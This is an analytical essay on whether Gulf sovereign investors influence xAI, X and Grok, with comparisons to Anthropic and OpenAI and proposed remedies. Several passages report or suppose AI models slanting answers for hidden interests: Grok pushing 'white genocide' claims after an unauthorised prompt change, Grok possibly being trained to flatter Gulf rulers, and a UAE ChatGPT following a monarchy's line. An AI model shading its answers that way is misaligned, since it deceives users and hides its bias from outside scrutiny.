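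Musk had a role in the US government until May 2025. *Special Interests Over the Public Interest* (2025), a report by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, alleges that he and people acting for him were involved in dozens of actions that raised questions about corruption and conflicts of interest, and it includes a section on foreign deals. The report is mainly about what Musk's companies gained from his position, whereas foreign influence over xAI would require a Gulf investor to have gained something from the lab.

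Even allowing for exaggeration, some of the investors' own publicity also fits badly with the claim that they are passive shareholders who only want returns. Humain said its xAI investment and the Saudi data-centre plan would together "deepen long-term alignment" between the companies, Gulf Times reported. After SpaceX listed, the Saudi-owned newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat called the Gulf a "historic partner in shaping the future of space and artificial intelligence".

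### What research has found about sovereign funds

Economists have studied for years whether sovereign funds invest for political reasons. Their evidence comes mostly from before the AI boom and from ordinary companies.

*The Investment Strategies of Sovereign Wealth Funds* (Bernstein, Lerner and Schoar, 2013) examined 2,662 investments that 29 funds made between 1984 and 2007. Funds with politicians in their governance were much more likely to invest at home. They also tended to buy into industries with high price-to-earnings ratios, which fell over the following year. Funds that used outside managers did better on this measure. Ministers sit on the boards of QIA and OIA, so both resemble the funds with politicians in their governance, which had the worse results.

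*The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount* (Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson, 2015) compares 1,018 purchases of listed shares by sovereign funds with 5,975 by private investors. Share prices rose after both kinds of purchase were announced, but by less when the buyer was a sovereign fund. The gap was wider when the fund took a board seat, or when a fund under strict government control bought a larger stake. The economists read this as a sign that political influence reduces a company's value.

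In a third study, *Bilateral Political Relations and Sovereign Wealth Fund Investment*, Knill, Lee and Mauck (2012) found that funds preferred to invest in countries that had weaker political relations with their own governments. Those relations had less effect on how much the funds invested than on where. The result suggests that these funds had some aim besides return, but it is a poor guide to the Gulf stakes in xAI, because Qatar, the UAE and Saudi Arabia are all American security partners.

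Together these studies make it hard to accept that sovereign funds are always ordinary investors, but they don't show funds using their shares to change what a company makes. None of the three examined individual shareholder votes, and a fund with political appointees could get worse results simply because its managers are less skilled. The finding about board seats is the most relevant to xAI, but no Gulf investor is known to have had a seat on xAI's board.

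### Saudi and Emirati requests to X

The best-documented conduct concerns X, which has belonged to the same group as Grok since March 2025. On 13 July 2026, X began geo-blocking accounts at the Saudi authorities' request, hiding them from users in Saudi Arabia. ALQST, a Saudi human rights group in exile, counted at least 65 blocked accounts, including its own, within about three weeks (*X joins list of platforms geo-blocking human rights accounts*, 2026). X emailed the account owners that it was complying with local law. The prosecutor's ruling attached to the emails did not identify any offending posts.

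In May the Saudi prosecutor gave X 48 hours to block the accounts and said nobody could appeal, according to Sanad's *X notifies several opposition activist accounts of official requests to block them*. X initially declined and told the affected users so, according to Women Journalists Without Chains' *Saudi Arabia*. It is unclear why X had changed its position by July.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Government | What happened |
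|---|---|---|---|
| From March | Meta | Saudi Arabia and UAE | Blocked more than 100 accounts on Facebook and Instagram |
| Reported in April | X | UAE | Blocked opposition accounts and more than 35 accounts of journalists, researchers and media outlets |
| Late May | X | Saudi Arabia | Took no action |
| From 13 July | X | Saudi Arabia | Blocked at least 65 accounts |
| By 20 November | Meta, X, Google, Snap and TikTok | Saudi Arabia | Had blocked more than 300 accounts between them |

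The November total comes from DAWN's *Meta, X, YouTube, Snap, TikTok* (2026), a joint statement by five rights groups. The people affected include American citizens and permanent residents (McTighe, 2026).

X would probably have blocked the accounts even without Saudi shareholders. Meta blocked accounts before X did, and did so for both governments. ALQST's *Meta blocks human rights accounts from reaching audiences in Saudi Arabia* names some of the same people that X later blocked. Google did much the same on YouTube. Neither Meta nor Google has sold a Gulf state a large stake in a private funding round, yet both complied. Snap and TikTok are less useful comparisons because Prince Alwaleed announced a 2.3% stake in Snap in 2018 and MGX owns 15% of TikTok's American business.

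X also complies with demands from governments that are not known to own any of it. In October 2026, journalists' unions complained that it was reportedly complying with Turkish demands to block reporters and news outlets, according to The News International's *X faces pressure to reject Turkey's broad requests to block accounts* (2026). X's first transparency report under Musk showed that it had complied with nearly 71% of government removal requests, about 20 percentage points more than in 2021 (The Washington Times, 2024). The increase covers requests from all governments, so Gulf money is unlikely to explain it.

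The timing also counts against the simple explanation that X complied because Saudi investors bought shares. X turned the Saudis down in late May, about two weeks before SpaceX priced its offering, when Gulf funds were preparing orders worth billions of dollars. It had more reason to please Saudi investors then than a month after the money had arrived, when it gave way. The threat of losing access to a large Saudi audience fits this sequence better. Gulf governments had also tightened their control of online speech after the United States and Israel began striking Iran in February.

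None of this rules out a smaller effect, which the comparison with Meta can't detect. Saudi shareholders might have led X to stop resisting sooner, or made Musk less willing to fight the Saudi government publicly.

Requests for user data are potentially more serious than geo-blocking, because a name or phone number could lead to an arrest. X publishes the number of these requests from each country, the number of accounts they cover and how often it complied. It counts a request as met if it disclosed "some or all" of what the government wanted, so a country's compliance rate can't show whether X handed over a dissident's identity or only a trivial account detail. In the known Saudi theft of Twitter data, in 2014 and 2015, employees took the data. No Gulf investor is known to have obtained user data through its shareholding.

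### The X merger, Grok and the Saudi data centre

Prince Alwaleed, a Gulf investor, said he had asked Musk to merge X and xAI. The merger moved the prince's money from a struggling social network into an AI lab. If his request caused the merger, it would be the clearest case of shareholder influence over xAI, but Musk may well have already intended to merge the companies. He owned most of X, so the merger helped him more than it helped the prince, and it gave xAI full control of the posts it used to train Grok. An xAI investor also said that Musk had not sought investors' approval.

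Grok's answers would be a more direct test of investors' influence. xAI can change them without retraining the model by rewriting the system prompt, the instructions Grok receives before each conversation. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and then started publishing its prompts. An instruction to praise a Gulf ruler would be risky to include in a published prompt, but xAI could train Grok to do the same with no instruction for outsiders to read.

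It is unclear whether Grok treats Gulf rulers more gently than others. A researcher could test this by asking several versions of Grok the same questions, in Arabic and English, about the Saudi crown prince, the Emir of Qatar and the King of Jordan. Jordan has no known stake in xAI, so its king would serve as a comparison. If answers about the Gulf rulers became gentler after an investment, that would be some evidence of influence, particularly if ChatGPT and Claude did not change in the same way. The researcher would still need to distinguish favouring shareholders from complying with local law, which Humain's planned national version of Grok will have to follow anyway.

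The plan for a Saudi data centre shows that Humain, a Gulf state-owned company, matters to xAI, but Humain's shares in xAI probably didn't lead to the plan. xAI announced the site before Humain invested, so if one led to the other, the contract more likely led to the investment. Humain wanted customers and xAI wanted electricity and chips, which would be reason enough for a deal even if Humain had owned no shares. Amazon already ran data centres in the UAE and Bahrain without a comparable Gulf stake.

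Neither xAI nor Humain has published security terms for Grok models that might run in Humain's data centers, so outsiders can't check whether Humain received better access than an ordinary landlord would.

The lack of a proven case is better evidence against visible favours than against hidden ones. When X blocks 65 activists, they get emails and tell the press, and a board seat for a Gulf fund would appear in SpaceX's filings. xAI has had named Gulf investors for two and a half years, and no large public favour has emerged that other companies didn't also grant. That is moderately good evidence that there hasn't been one. It is weak evidence against a phone call, a softened answer or a project that Musk quietly dropped, because the people who know about those have no reason to talk.

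### Two rival labs with Gulf shareholders

Anthropic is a useful comparison because it first tried to keep such investors out. In 2024, when the bankrupt exchange FTX was selling its Anthropic shares, Anthropic ruled out Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund on national-security grounds, GZERO Media reported. An Abu Dhabi state company bought almost $500 million of the shares. The following year Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, decided to approach the UAE and Qatar directly. "I really wish we weren't in this position, but we are," he wrote, according to The American Bazaar. He thought Anthropic would fall behind without the money.

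He planned to take it without granting anything else, even if investors asked. In September 2025 Anthropic named QIA as a "significant" investor in a $13 billion round, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar's $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025). QIA and MGX both joined its $30 billion round in February 2026 and its $65 billion round in May. Anthropic's October filing to go public left the founders in control, according to Hoffman, Gold and Goswami's *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (2026). The filing also showed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, so Anthropic still needs capital.

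On whether Gulf money has changed what Anthropic does, The Intercept pointed to a May 2026 policy paper in which the company warned against authoritarian AI and concentrated on China, without mentioning its Emirati shareholder. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told the publication that the UAE also uses AI surveillance extensively and that Anthropic's position looked cynical. Anthropic declined to comment.

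That is a charge of hypocrisy, which is easier to support than a charge of influence. Anthropic had campaigned against China's access to AI before QIA or MGX joined its rounds, and China has frontier labs of its own while the UAE depends on American ones. The Intercept also found internet records suggesting that staff at MGX and G42 can use Claude, but so can staff at many other companies. The clearest effect came before the two funds invested, when Anthropic abandoned its own rule about whose money to take because it needed capital. xAI never had such a rule, so no similar change could have been observed there.

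OpenAI's ties to Abu Dhabi are closer than xAI's. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both MGX, an OpenAI shareholder, and G42, OpenAI's data-centre partner. Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI and G42 were adapting ChatGPT for the UAE government. This version would be fluent in the local dialect and might restrict some content. One unnamed person who had worked on it said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line.

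If the report is right, OpenAI was preparing to change its model's answers for a government whose investment company is a shareholder. The shareholding may not be the reason, though. The UAE government is also a large customer, and OpenAI told Albergotti that the ordinary ChatGPT would also obey local laws and would tell users when a restriction applied. Facebook, Google and Apple have long removed material so that they can operate in particular countries.

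In October 2025, MGX bought OpenAI stock in a secondary sale, so the money went to existing shareholders rather than to OpenAI. A fund can gain more leverage from money it might invest next year than from shares it already owns, and OpenAI was then seeking another $50 billion. Humain could have had the same kind of leverage before SpaceX went public. In OpenAI's case, the customer, the data-centre partner and the shareholder also answer to one man, so it is almost impossible to tell which of them is making a request.

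### Possible remedies

Congress could require frontier labs to publish their side agreements with state-owned investors. These would show whether any Gulf fund had an observer, a veto or a right to technical information at xAI, which is the main question about the stakes. Labs would object that such contracts contain prices and product plans. Publishing a short list of each investor's rights, without the commercial terms, would meet much of this objection. It would be harder to deal with promises made outside a contract, which may be the most important ones. Amodei was worried about an expectation of future money, which a contract would not have recorded.

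A stricter rule would require state-owned investors to file with CFIUS before closing a deal for any stake in a frontier lab. An investor can now avoid filing by staying below 25% of the votes and taking no special rights. The new rule would cover only a handful of labs, so the extra work should be manageable for a committee that received 347 filings in 2025. It would also have settled whether CFIUS could review the stakes that Humain, QIA, OIA and MGX bought directly from xAI.

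The rule's weakness is how it would define a state investor. A rule covering majority state-owned companies would miss Kingdom Holding, because PIF owns only 16.8% of it. It would cover Singapore's GIC, which helped lead Anthropic's latest funding round, according to Zawya, and which few people in Washington regard as a threat. Congress could exempt friendly countries, but the Gulf states would ask to be exempted too. The rule would also have to exempt shares bought on the stock market, or Norway's oil fund would need permission to track an index. That exemption would let a Gulf fund buy SpaceX stock on Nasdaq without a review.

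Investors and labs would add that most of these stakes carry no rights, so reviewing them would delay investment without making anyone safer. Sarah Bauerle Danzman told ProPublica that the key question is access to nonpublic information. If so, a filing rule should depend on what access an investor has, not on who owns the fund. But outsiders can't tell what access an investor has without some disclosure, so her test works better if labs must at least tell CFIUS what each state investor can see.

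Women Journalists Without Chains wants X to publish who asked for each restriction, the legal basis, the content concerned and X's own assessment of the effect on human rights. Researchers could then compare how X treats Saudi and Turkish requests. Some governments would forbid publication, and X might have to choose between transparency and staying available in those countries. Even full records wouldn't show whether anyone at X had thought about the shareholders.

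None of these rules would cover data centres, where a Gulf partner may have more power over a lab than its shares give it. The Commerce Department could use its chip licences to require inspections of any foreign site that holds closed model weights, and publish a summary of the security conditions. Host governments may resent American inspectors, and a detailed account of the defences would help attackers. Gulf buyers could also turn to Chinese chips if the terms became too strict, though so far they have tried hard to keep access to American ones.
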